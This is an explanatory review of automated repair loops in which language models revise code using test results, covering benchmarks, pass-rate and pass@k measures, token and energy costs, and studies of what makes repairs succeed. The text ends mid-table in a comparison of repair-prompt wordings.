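# Iterative repair of AI-written code with test results: gains in correctness and costs in tokens, time and energy

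## What is a repair loop, and how are its gains and costs counted?

In a repair loop, a language model writes a program, ordinary software runs it against tests, and if a test fails, the code and the error message go back to the model for another try. The loop ends when the tests pass or the retries run out. People who program with chatbots do the same by hand when they paste an error message back into the chat. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated version as a standard part of software engineering tools that use language models. Coding agents, which are models that read files, edit code and run commands over many turns, go through such loops internally.

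Every try after the first is another model call that costs money, adds waiting time and uses electricity. Deciding how many tries to allow therefore requires counting both the additional tasks solved and the resources used.

### From task description to stopping rule

The loop starts from a task description, p. In the simplest experiments, this is the opening line of a Python function plus a sentence or two on what the function should do. The model, M, returns a first attempt, `c_0 = M(p)`, before receiving any test results. A script then extracts the code from the reply, since models often surround code with explanations. This step can affect the measured scores. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, put seven models through a repair loop. The reasoning text of one of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got mixed up with its code, which lowered the score of its first attempts.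 Some of that model's later "repairs" were probably just cleaner formatting.

The software then runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty or malicious program can do little damage, usually with a time limit (15 seconds per test in Arimbur's set-up). If all tests pass, the loop ends. If not, the software records the error, e_0. The information gained from running the code is called "execution feedback". It can show that the code is not valid Python (a syntax error), refers to a variable that does not exist (a name error), runs until the time limit stops it, or finishes but returns a wrong result. Tests usually consist of assertions, statements that a certain call must give a certain value, so a wrong result shows up as an assertion error. This was the most common kind of failure among the first attempts of all seven of Arimbur's models on HumanEval, a set of short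 Python problems.

The repair prompt then puts three things together: the task, the failed code and the error. Arimbur writes the step as

`c_i = M(p, c_(i-1), e_(i-1))`

where c_i is the code from round i and e_i the error that this code produces. One repair round is one such call followed by a new test run. In this formula the model receives only its latest attempt, and older failures drop out. Other loops keep the whole conversation, so that the prompt for round 4 contains four failed programs and four error messages. Kiecker and colleagues rebuilt one of the tools they studied, OpenCodeInterpreter, to work this way. The model then has a record of what has not worked, but its input gets longer with every round.

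The loop also needs a cap, called the retry budget, because a model can keep revising its code without getting closer to a fix. On one problem in Arimbur's experiments, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went from an assertion error to a name error, then to two more assertion errors and finally to a timeout, which used up its five attempts. Arimbur allowed four repair rounds, while Kiecker and colleagues allowed ten. Kiecker and colleagues complain that toolmakers mostly pick a small number without giving any evidence for it. A designer can also set the budget in tokens or joules.

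### A small bug, start to finish

In this invented example, a model must write a function `second_largest(nums)` that returns the second largest distinct value in a list. Its first attempt is below, along with three tests.

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]

assert second_largest([4, 1, 3]) == 3
assert second_largest([5, 5, 2]) == 2
assert second_largest([-1, -7]) == -7
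```

The function sorts the list and takes the last value but one. That works for the first test. In the second, the sorted list is 2, 5, 5, and the last value but one is 5 instead of 2, because the code ignores the word "distinct". Python stops at the first failed assertion, so the third test never runs. The loop now sends the model a text such as this:

```text
Task: Write a function second_largest(nums) that returns the
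second largest distinct value in a list.

Your previous code:
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]

It failed with this error:
  File "solution.py", line 5, in <module>
    assert second_largest([5, 5, 2]) == 2
AssertionError

Return a corrected version of the function.
```

The message contains the failed test but not the value that the function returned. To find the bug, the model has to work out for itself that the result was 5, and why. (A misspelt name would have given it much more to go on, since Python prints the name that it could not find.) The corrected function removes duplicates before sorting:

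```python
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(set(nums))[-2]
```

All three tests pass, and the loop stops after two model calls, one of which was a repair round. A function with a special case for the list 5, 5, 2 would also have passed. Careful experiments therefore separate visible tests, whose results the loop may use, from hidden tests, which only grade the final code.

### Self-Debug and its predecessors

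Automatic code repair is older than today's language models, but it used to require a specially trained model. A person could also supply the feedback. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, had people give a Google model short hints about its mistakes, and the share of problems it solved rose from 30% to 65% over four turns of dialogue.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the loop in its present form. Its method, Self-Debug, uses a prompt with a few worked examples and needs no human help or extra training. Each turn has up to three steps: the model generates code, explains it in plain language, and receives a feedback message about whether it is correct. Where unit tests (small tests of single functions) exist, the feedback comes from running them. The paper capped the loop at ten turns,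 but successful runs mostly ended within three.

Around the same time, other researchers proposed methods, such as Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its own output and then revises it. Unlike a test run, such criticism adds no information from outside the model. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of test runs by switching them off. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, GPT-4 solved 72.8% at the first attempt, about 76% after debugging without test runs and about 80% after debugging with them. Self-Debug also relies on the model's own judgement in its variant for database queries, where no unit tests exist.

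### Four benchmarks

Most experiments on repair loops use one of four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. HumanEval comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced the coding model Codex. Austin and colleagues made MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) by asking crowdworkers for tasks that a beginner could solve. The other two are newer and harder. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses problems from programming contests, and *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses problems from the code-sharing site GitHub.

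| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it must write | How tests grade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Opening line and description of a function | One Python function (164 problems) | 7.7 tests per problem on average |
| MBPP | Usually a one-sentence description | One Python function, typically about five lines (974 problems) | Three assertions |
| LiveCodeBench | A contest problem with sample inputs and outputs | A full solution (511 problems by May 2024) | About 17 tests on average, most of them hidden |
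| SWE-bench | A bug report or feature request and the whole codebase | A change to the codebase (2,294 problems) | Tests that failed before the fix, plus tests of what already worked |

HumanEval and MBPP are now easy. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per problem in 2021. In Arimbur's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fast model from 2025, reached 96.3% with repair. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models and are close to the highest level observed, and they cite HumanEval as one that saturated quickly. Old problems also leak into training data, so Jain and colleagues attach a release date to every contest problem in LiveCodeBench, which lets testers use only problems newer than the model. With the same number of repair rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only 16%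 of a sample of 50 LiveCodeBench problems, though unfamiliar rules for input and output explain part of the drop.

In SWE-bench, by contrast, a model has to fix a problem in an existing codebase, which has 438,000 lines on average. The human fix changes about 33 of them. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the problems. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset of 500 problems, was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI stopped reporting the score because many of the remaining problems had faulty tests and because some of the solutions had appeared in models' training data. The model has no access to the grading tests, so a repair loop on SWE-bench has to rely on tests already in the codebase or tests the model writes itself.

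### Measures of success

The basic measure is the cumulative pass rate, the share of tasks solved by the end of a given round. In Arimbur's run of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, the model solved 136 of the 164 HumanEval problems at the first attempt and 11, 2, 3 and 1 more in the four repair rounds, leaving 11 unsolved. The cumulative pass rate rose from 82.9% (136 of 164) to 93.3% (153 of 164). The repair gain is the difference, 10.4 percentage points. Each problem accounts for 0.6 points, and Arimbur advises caution with differences below about 2 points.

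A repair gain is hard to interpret without the success rate of the first attempts, because anything that makes those attempts worse leaves more to repair and makes the gain look larger. Kiecker and colleagues ran OpenCodeInterpreter once with the tests in the first prompt and once without. Without the tests, very few first attempts succeeded, and the first repair round raised the completion rate by 871%, compared with 4.6% when the tests were included. These percentages are relative increases, so a rise from 10% to 20% of tasks would count as 100%, not 10 percentage points.

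The alternative to repair is resampling: drawing new, independent programs from the original task without showing the model its failures. Its measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k such programs passes the tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew a larger number n of programs for each problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

`pass@k = 1 - C(n-c, k) / C(n, k)`

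where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible choices of k programs that contain only failures. Suppose that a model writes ten programs and three pass. For k = 2 there are 45 possible pairs, and 21 of them consist of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 - 21/45, or 0.53. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@2 directly from the observed pass rate, here 1 - (1 - 0.3)^2 = 0.51, gives a result that is too low on average. The error shrinks as n grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 50 of 200 programs pass, where pass@10 is 0.948 with the estimator and 0.944 with the simpler formula.

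Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100, so extra attempts help a great deal even without feedback from failed ones. A loop with five attempts is therefore best compared with pass@5, not pass@1. Arimbur, like Jain and colleagues, calls results after repair "pass@1", which can confuse readers because the model may have had several attempts by then.

### Measures of cost

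Models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word or part of one. Input tokens are what the model reads, and output tokens are what it writes. Output includes reasoning tokens, the working-out that many recent models produce before the answer, often out of the user's sight. Leaving these out can reverse a comparison between models. In Arimbur's main count, which excludes them, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 162,000 tokens on HumanEval and had the fewest tokens per point of repair gain of the seven models. With reasoning included, it used about 994,000 tokens and had the most per point.

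A model call has two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, as *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains, the processor works through the whole input in parallel and stores intermediate results in the key-value cache. In decoding, it produces the output one token at a time, reading from that cache at every step. Prefill draws high power for a short time, while decoding draws less power over many steps. Longer inputs add work to prefill, and longer outputs add work to decoding. *Towards Green AI* (2026) uses this distinction to study the energy needs of code generation. A repair prompt contains the old code and the error as well as the task, so every repair round starts with more prefill than the first attempt.

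Prompt caching avoids some of this extra work. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored results for that part and process only the rest. Loops that keep the whole conversation benefit most, because each prompt repeats the previous one and adds to the end.

The most useful single figure for energy is energy per solved task, which is the total energy used on a set of tasks, including failures, divided by the number solved. Suppose that first attempts at 100 tasks use 20,000 joules (a joule is one watt for one second) and solve 70, or about 286 joules per solved task. A repair round on the other 30 uses a further 9,000 joules and solves 10. The overall average rises to about 363 joules per solved task, well below the 900 joules that the repair round used for each extra solution.

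## How much does a repair loop raise the pass rate, and in which rounds?

On short Python problems, repair loops raised the pass rates of models from 2024 and 2025 by about 5 to 30 percentage points, and most of the gain came in the first two rounds. On harder problems the gains were spread over more rounds. Debugging accounts for only part of these gains, because a repair round also lets a model clean up its formatting, read tests that the first prompt left out, or simply try again.

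### Seven models, four repair rounds

Arimbur gives the most detailed round-by-round figures, from tests of four of Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had up to four repair rounds on HumanEval and on 257 problems from a cleaned-up version of MBPP. The first prompt contained only the function's opening line and its description. All the models always picked the likeliest next token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt should produce the same code every time.

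The table shows cumulative pass rates in percent for four of the models. The LiveCodeBench rows come from a small trial with 50 contest problems, and Arimbur reports only the first and last rates for that trial.

| Benchmark | Model | First attempt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 9.8 |
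| HumanEval | Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 14.0 |
| HumanEval | Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 9.8 |
| MBPP | Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 16.0 |
| MBPP | Llama 4 Scout | 65.4 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 17.9 |
| MBPP | Qwen3 32B | 70.8 | 81.7 | 85.6 | 87.9 | 88.3 | 17.5 |
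| MBPP | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8 | 86.8 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 30.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | – | – | – | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama 4 Scout | 6.0 | – | – | – | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3 32B | 8.0 | – | – | – | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0 | – | – | – | 16.0 | 16.0 |

Gains across all seven models ranged from 4.9 points (Qwen3) to 17.1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) on HumanEval, and from 16.0 (the smallest Llama) to 30.0 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) on MBPP. Earlier researchers had found that repair could make weaker models from 2022 and 2023 perform worse. Arimbur concludes that newer models can use an error message without special training, even at 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size).

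The first repair round helped most in every case. The first two rounds brought 76 to 95% of the total gain, and both extremes came from Llama 3.3 70B, with 76% on HumanEval and 95% on MBPP. Some published scores already include a repair round. In the benchmark described on Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* page, a model that fails the tests receives the errors and tries again, and the main score is the pass rate after this second attempt. That score should not be compared with first-attempt scores from elsewhere.

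The repair gain is also a poor measure of how well a model repairs code. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each repaired 16 HumanEval problems, so both gained 9.8 percentage points. But Llama had failed 54 problems at the first attempt and Flash 22, so Llama repaired 30% of its failures and Flash 73%.

Small differences between later rounds may well be noise. For a separate comparison of prompts, Arimbur reran the first two rounds with Llama 3.3 70B, using the same wording as before. Despite greedy decoding, the first-attempt pass rate fell from 82.9% to 81.1%, and the rate after two rounds fell from 90.9% to 87.8%. Arimbur suspects that the company hosting the model served slightly different versions on different days. The second drop, about 3 points, is larger than the combined gain from rounds 3 and 4 on HumanEval for six of the seven models.

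### Up to ten rounds

Kiecker and colleagues ran their loops for longer. They tested four published tools, one of them in two versions, and a plain chat loop as a baseline, each with Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Only INTERVENOR and OpenCodeInterpreter write code from a description. LDB translates code between programming languages, and CASCADE and the chat loop write tests.

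The next table shows the percentage increase in the share of completed tasks in each round, relative to the previous round and averaged over the three models. The last column compounds the averages for rounds 5 to 10, so its total is only approximate.

| Tool | Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Rounds 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | Code from a description | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
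| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | Code from a description | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| INTERVENOR | Code from a description | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| LDB | Translating code | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| CASCADE | Writing tests | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Plain chat loop | Writing tests | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.8 |

Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three or four repair rounds bring the vast majority of the achievable gain. That fits most rows well, but it fits INTERVENOR less well because roughly a fifth of its total gain came after round 4, though each of those late rounds added at most about one HumanEval problem per model. The plain chat loop also kept improving for longer than the specialised tools. The researchers did not repeat every run, so it is hard to tell how much of this late improvement would recur.

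The 871% increase multiplies the share of completed tasks by 9.7. Since no share can exceed 100%, at least one of the three models must have completed about 10% of the tasks or fewer at the first attempt. In later rounds, the two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter behaved almost the same.

Similarly, with LDB, Qwen3.5 started near 30% and Gemma 4 near 85%, but both levelled off at about the same point. Since Qwen3.5 eventually translated about as many programs as Gemma 4, it seems unlikely that it was that much worse at translating to begin with. Kiecker and colleagues found that the shape of the curve depended more on the tool, including what its feedback contained, than on the model.

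### Harder problems

Arimbur's LiveCodeBench trial suggests that repair also helps on contest problems, but it is too small to show how much. It used 50 problems, of which only 9 were in the hard category. Each problem accounts for 2 percentage points of the pass rate, so the 2-point gains for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 each come from one repaired problem.

In *A-ProS*, Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in September and October 2025. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 a set of 167 problems from the World Finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, and submitted the code to an online judge. After each failure, a second model read the code and the judge's verdict and wrote hints for the next try. The loop allowed three repair rounds.

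GPT-5 solved 39 problems on the first attempt and between 85 and 90 by the end, depending on which model wrote the hints. With hints from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, it solved 25 more problems in the first repair round, 15 in the second and 11 in the third. With hints from Llama 3.3 70B, it solved 20, 14 and 14, so the gains had not slowed between the second round and the third, when the retries ran out.

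GPT-4's gains did not shrink from round to round. It solved 15 problems at first, then 3, 6 and 7 more with hints from Codestral, a model specialised in code, or 7, 8 and 8 more with hints from DeepSeek-R1. Across the six pairings, the first two repair rounds produced 56 to 85% of the total gain, compared with 76 to 95% for Arimbur's models. The true difference is probably larger, because the loop of Tabassum and colleagues ended one round earlier, which raises the first two rounds' share of the gain.

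The rule that two rounds are enough holds for problems that a model can mostly solve anyway. On the 200 easier contest problems that Tabassum and colleagues also tried, each round solved fewer new problems than the one before, as usual. GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1 solved 41 at first, then 20, 12 and 9 more.

The gains in this experiment are hard to interpret because GPT-5 had information that contestants do not get. For the ICPC problems, the researchers used a judge account with special access to see the input and expected output of the hidden test that the code had failed, and they included both in the next prompt. One revealed test does not give away the solution, since a problem usually has 50 to 200 hidden tests and the code must pass them all.

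### What a measured gain consists of

The simplest errors for a repair round to fix are in the format of the answer. Arimbur retested Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on. Long reasoning texts ended up in the code and caused syntax errors, and the first-attempt pass rate on HumanEval fell from 87.8% to 75.0%. The repair gain, the usual measure of a loop's effectiveness, nearly tripled from 4.9 to 14.0 points, even though the final pass rate fell from 92.7% to 89.0%.

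The same problem lowered the first-attempt pass rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the largest HumanEval gain in the study. On LiveCodeBench, none of Gemini 2.5 Flash's first attempts passed, although much weaker models got some right. Unfamiliar input and output rules probably account for part of Flash's 16-point gain there.

A second part of the gain comes from information that was missing from the first prompt. MBPP descriptions usually do not give the function's name. A model asked for "a function that returns the second largest distinct value in a list" may call it `find_second_largest`, while the tests call `second_largest`. Python then reports that `second_largest` does not exist, and the model repairs the code by renaming the function. This probably explains most of the 871% for OpenCodeInterpreter without tests. Kiecker and colleagues do not break down the failures by type but point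 to the missing tests as the main difference between the two versions.

Arimbur's first prompts did include the name. But an MBPP description is often a single vague sentence, while HumanEval descriptions often include examples of correct results. When code fails a test, Python's error message can show the failed assertion, which contains the right answer for that input. This may help explain why every model gained more on MBPP than on HumanEval. Arimbur offers two other reasons. First attempts on MBPP failed more often, which left more to repair, and its shorter problems may be easier to diagnose.

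In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of showing a model the tests from the effect of repair. They asked Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for short Python programs that had to work and withstand a particular kind of attack. The models could see one set of tests, and the researchers graded the final code on a hidden set. Putting the visible tests in the first prompt, with no repair, raised success on the hidden tests by 19.3 points on average. It raised success in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in two.

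Including the tests in the first prompt also left the repair loop with fewer failures to fix. On the two benchmarks where Liang and colleagues ran both versions with the same form of feedback, the code failed a visible test in 139 of 330 runs when the first prompt contained only the requirement, and in 47 of 330 when it also contained the tests. Successful repairs fell from 36 to 18. On these tasks, about half of the apparent repairs made up for information that the model could have had from the start. The 18 repairs that remained cannot have consisted only of memorised answers to the visible tests, because hidden tests were used for grading. With just 31 tasks, none of the differences between methods is statistically significant.

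One way to give feedback without revealing the tests is to show the model only the messages from a compiler, the program that translates code into a form the computer can run. These messages point out broken code but contain no expected results. In *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark covering several programming languages, such feedback raised the pass rate by about 5 points on average. Rust gained the most because many first attempts in that language did not compile and its error messages are unusually detailed.

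In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) told models only that their code had failed. They used small sets of problems from HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, where each solution has to build on the solution to a simpler problem. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more of the problems with five tries when it was told about each failure than when the tries were independent. This feedback contains no test data, so Sonnet must have found most of the mistakes it fixed by rereading its code. The same feedback changed the results of two weaker models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, by at most 3.3 points in either direction.

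The four models in that experiment differed much more when the feedback included the failed tests. On HumanEval Pro, the gap between the best and worst model was 10.8 points with five independent tries and 51.7 points with five tries and test details. Test details therefore help some models more than others, and interpreting a failed test correctly is a separate skill. Yen and colleagues warn that test details show the model part of what the grader checks, so the resulting score measures success when the model has that information.

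A repair loop can also raise the pass rate simply because the model tries again, whatever the feedback says. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) tested this with placebo feedback. Compared with drawing new samples, real feedback seemed to help one Qwen model and hurt another, but the placebo produced both effects too. The experiment was about writing tests rather than programs, and the researchers designed part of it after seeing earlier results, so it does not prove that feedback is useless. It does show why a rising pass rate alone cannot prove that a model used the feedback.

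In Arimbur's loop, the model stops revising a program once it passes, so the cumulative pass rate can only rise or stay level. "Every model improved" therefore means only that each model repaired at least one problem. The loop can preserve every success only because it uses the same tests for stopping and for grading.

Grading with hidden tests reveals when a repair loop makes a program worse. When Liang and colleagues sent back the complete error logs, the loop repaired 83 programs and broke 3 that had met both requirements. In 15 of the 465 runs, the first attempt passed the hidden tests of the program's ordinary function but the revised version failed them.

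### Current models without supplied tests

One recent experiment avoids most of these problems. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) tested models from 2026 on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate, for example, how a plate bends under load. Each model attempted every task five times, writing the code in a single pass each time. Six of the models then repeated the tasks as agents, which could run and revise their code before submitting it. The agents received no tests and had to devise their own checks. Grading software scored only the final code, comparing its results with those of a reference program.

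With SimpleAgent, a minimal set-up in which the model can only run Python or submit, DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate doubled from 32.9% to 65.9%. None of that gain can come from seeing the grading tests. Claude Opus 5 had less room to improve, but its chance of at least one success in three runs rose from 90.6% to 96.5%, and its chance of succeeding in all three rose from 65.9% to 77.1%. It also solved a task on the mathematics of a triangular plate element in two of five runs, after failing it in all five single passes.

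The agents decided when to run the code, so there is no round-by-round curve to compare with Arimbur's. They could also use up to two million tokens per run, and some of the improvement may come from the extra thinking this allowed.

In this study, results could get worse, and some did. Hamdi and colleagues compared the number of successful runs, out of five, for each of the 102 combinations of model and task. With SimpleAgent, 41 combinations did better than in a single pass and 12 did worse. With OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent with many more tools, 31 did better and 18 did worse. With only five runs on each side, some of these changes must be due to chance. Others occurred because runs hit the limit on tokens or time, as 83 of the 510 OpenHands runs did, compared with 9 of the 510 SimpleAgent runs. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved one task in all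 five single passes but in none of its five OpenHands runs, because it used up its tokens every time before submitting anything. GPT-5.6 Luna went from five successes to none on another task even though it finished and submitted its code in all five runs.

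## What decides whether a repair succeeds?

A repair is most likely to succeed when the error message points to the mistake and the model is already close to being able to solve the task. Records of what the program did while running, facts about the surrounding code and a better-worded prompt can also raise the success rate, sometimes by more than extra rounds of repair do. Criticism from another model call is much less reliable when it isn't based on a test run.

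### The error message and the task

Arimbur's seven models produced 229 failed first attempts on HumanEval, and the loop repaired 119 (52%). The models repaired about 77% of name errors, 66% of syntax errors and 45% of assertion errors.

The message for a name error gives most of the diagnosis. If a program uses `math.sqrt` without importing `math`, Python prints the line number and `name 'math' is not defined`, and adding one import line fixes it. The message for a syntax error also gives a line number, but it marks where Python could no longer parse the code, and the mistake may be further up. Some syntax errors have a larger cause, such as a function that the model never finished writing.

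When a test fails with an assertion error, as in the `second_largest` example, the model has to find the fault itself by rechecking the logic it got wrong. On MBPP, where the functions are shorter, the models repaired about 63% of assertion errors.

Whether a repair succeeds may depend more on the difficulty of the task than on the error message. A forgotten import can occur in a program that is otherwise right, while an assertion error often means that the whole approach is wrong. These rates therefore do not show that clearer messages would fix the remaining programs.

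*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* supports this view with tests of GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers ran several repair loops on each task, each starting from a different first attempt. A failed program was 36 times as likely to be repaired if at least one other first attempt at the same task had passed. So repair loops mostly fix bad attempts at tasks that the model can already solve some of the time.

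In about 38% of the runs that never recovered, the model returned the same wrong program for ten attempts. That figure was about 49% when the prompt contained the full history of earlier attempts. Including the history did not improve the overall recovery rate, and it made results on a set of competition problems 7.5 percentage points worse.

### Compiler errors, failed tests and later checks

A Java program has to compile before it can run, so the compiler catches many mistakes that Python reports only when it runs the faulty line. In *LLMLOOP*, Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) measured how much each source of feedback adds in Java. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to the 164 problems of HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval for several programming languages. Their software sent the model compiler errors first, then failures on example tests, then warnings from a program that inspects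 code without running it, and finally the results of generated tests. They graded the code with hidden tests after each stage.

Averaged over ten runs, the pass rate was 71.7% with no feedback, 76.4% after the compiler stage and 79.5% after the example tests. The later stages raised it only to 80.9%. Compiler feedback accounted for about half of the total gain, and the example tests for about a third.

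The order of the stages somewhat favours the compiler, which came first and had the easiest failures to work on. But the later stages also did little for other reasons. The inspection program looks for flaws such as unused variables, which rarely change a result. One of the two test generators, EvoSuite, derives its tests from what the code already does, so even a wrong program passes them. Tests written by the model can reveal a wrong result, but that stage solved only about two more problems on average, less than the variation between runs.

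LLMLOOP also makes the model's output more random when errors persist. Some of its repairs may therefore come from the added variety, and might have happened even with less informative feedback.

### Recording the program as it runs

When an assertion fails, a developer would often use a debugger to inspect the program's variables as it runs. LDB, the 2024 tool that Kiecker and colleagues used to translate code, gives a model similar information. It divides the program into blocks, records the variables' values in each block, and prompts the model to check the blocks one at a time. For the function `second_largest` in the earlier example, the record would have included the sorted list 2, 5, 5, which makes the repeated 5 easy to spot.

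*DynaFix* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to real bugs in Java projects and made a new recording after each attempted repair. The recordings contain variable values, the branches the program took and the chain of function calls.

One example is a function that calculates the distance between two points. It stores the sum of squared differences in a variable that is too small for large totals, so the sum overflows and becomes negative. The test software instead reports a "null pointer" error, which normally means that an object is missing. When the code had less helpful variable names, a model that had only this message added a pointless check for missing objects. The recording showed a sum of squares of -1,981,357,295. Squares cannot add up to a negative number, so this value led the model to find the overflow and switch to a larger number type.

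Huang and colleagues then separated the effect of the recordings from the effect of repeated feedback. They gave GPT-4o 255 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and told it which function was faulty. Every method could try up to 35 fixes per bug:

- With only the code and independent tries, GPT-4o fixed 70 bugs.
- With its earlier attempts and their test results, it fixed 71.
- With a recording of the original faulty program and independent tries, it fixed 87.
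- With earlier attempts, test results and updated recordings, it fixed 100.

Ordinary test feedback thus barely helped here, although it worked well on Arimbur's short Python problems. One likely reason is that a failed test in a large project can be far from the cause of the bug. The recordings supplied the missing information. DynaFix fixed 15 fewer bugs without the values of variables, 14 fewer without the branches, and 9 fewer without the function calls.

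DynaFix used an average of 80,058 tokens per bug, which cost about $0.25 at GPT-4o's prices. It used 7.6 times as many tokens on bugs it failed to fix as on those it fixed. In a comparison on 388 bugs, also with GPT-4o, DynaFix fixed 112, using about 96,000 tokens each. RepairAgent, a coding agent built for this kind of task, fixed 108, using about 312,000 tokens each. SWE-agent, a more general coding agent, fixed 90, using about 302,000 tokens each, but it took only 201 seconds per bug, compared with 586 for DynaFix. DynaFix spent most of its time compiling, testing and recording.

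DynaFix fixed 39% of the bugs confined to one function but only 7% of those that spanned several. Recordings of several functions are longer, so the relevant values are harder to find and the software has to cut some recordings to fit them into the prompt.

Recording intermediate values from the running program may also help when nobody has supplied tests. Chen (2025) argues in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* that tests a model writes for itself can be wrong and mislead the repair, and that using these intermediate values reduces the problem.

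### Facts missing from the prompt

Some repairs fail because the model lacks a fact that no error message contains. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied code that must stop with a particular error, called an exception, when something goes wrong. In one example, a fax service must throw a `FaxException` if a program tries to start it twice. To write this check, the model needs to know how the project creates a `FaxException` and which variable records that the service is already running. Both may be defined outside the function it has to change.

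The researchers removed such checks from 304 functions in 75 Java projects and asked Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B to put them back. The basic prompt contained the function and the tests for the exceptions. A richer prompt added facts about the project and how the tests ran. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded, with and without up to four repair rounds.

| Prompt and repair | Developers' tests | Developers' and generated tests |
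|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no repair | 73.4 | 63.6 |
| Basic prompt, four rounds | 83.8 | 71.1 |
| Added context, no repair | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Added context, four rounds | 96.0 | 79.0 |

Four rounds of feedback did not make up for the missing context. Most of the successful repairs came in the first round, and the model with the basic prompt made little progress after that. Adding the context and allowing repairs gave the best result. With the context, repair added 10.1 points on the developers' tests, which the loop also used for feedback, but only 3.2 points on the stricter set that included generated tests.

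The most useful facts were ones the model could put directly into its code. On the developers' tests, a list of available functions and variables raised the success rate of the basic prompt from 73.4% to 81.5%, and instructions for creating the exception raised it to 78.3%. Knowing which lines the tests had reached did not help on its own. This result may differ from DynaFix's because a list of executed lines contains much less information than the values of variables. GPT-4o may also be better at using such information than the Qwen model.

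### The wording of the repair prompt

The same error message can lead to different results depending on what the prompt asks the model to do with it. Arimbur compared three prompts on HumanEval, with two repair rounds each. The minimal prompt gave the error and asked for a corrected function. The second asked the model to explain the bug in one or two sentences before fixing it. The third asked it to reason step by step about what the error meant, what had caused it and how to fix it.

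The next table shows how many failed first attempts each model repaired. A rate limit interrupted Scout's run with the minimal prompt.

| Model | Minimal | Explain, then fix | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 56 | 17 of 56 | 19 of 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 of 31 | 18 of 28 | 20 of 26 |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 15 of 36 | 17 of 34 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6 of 20 | 10 of 19 | 12 of 17 |

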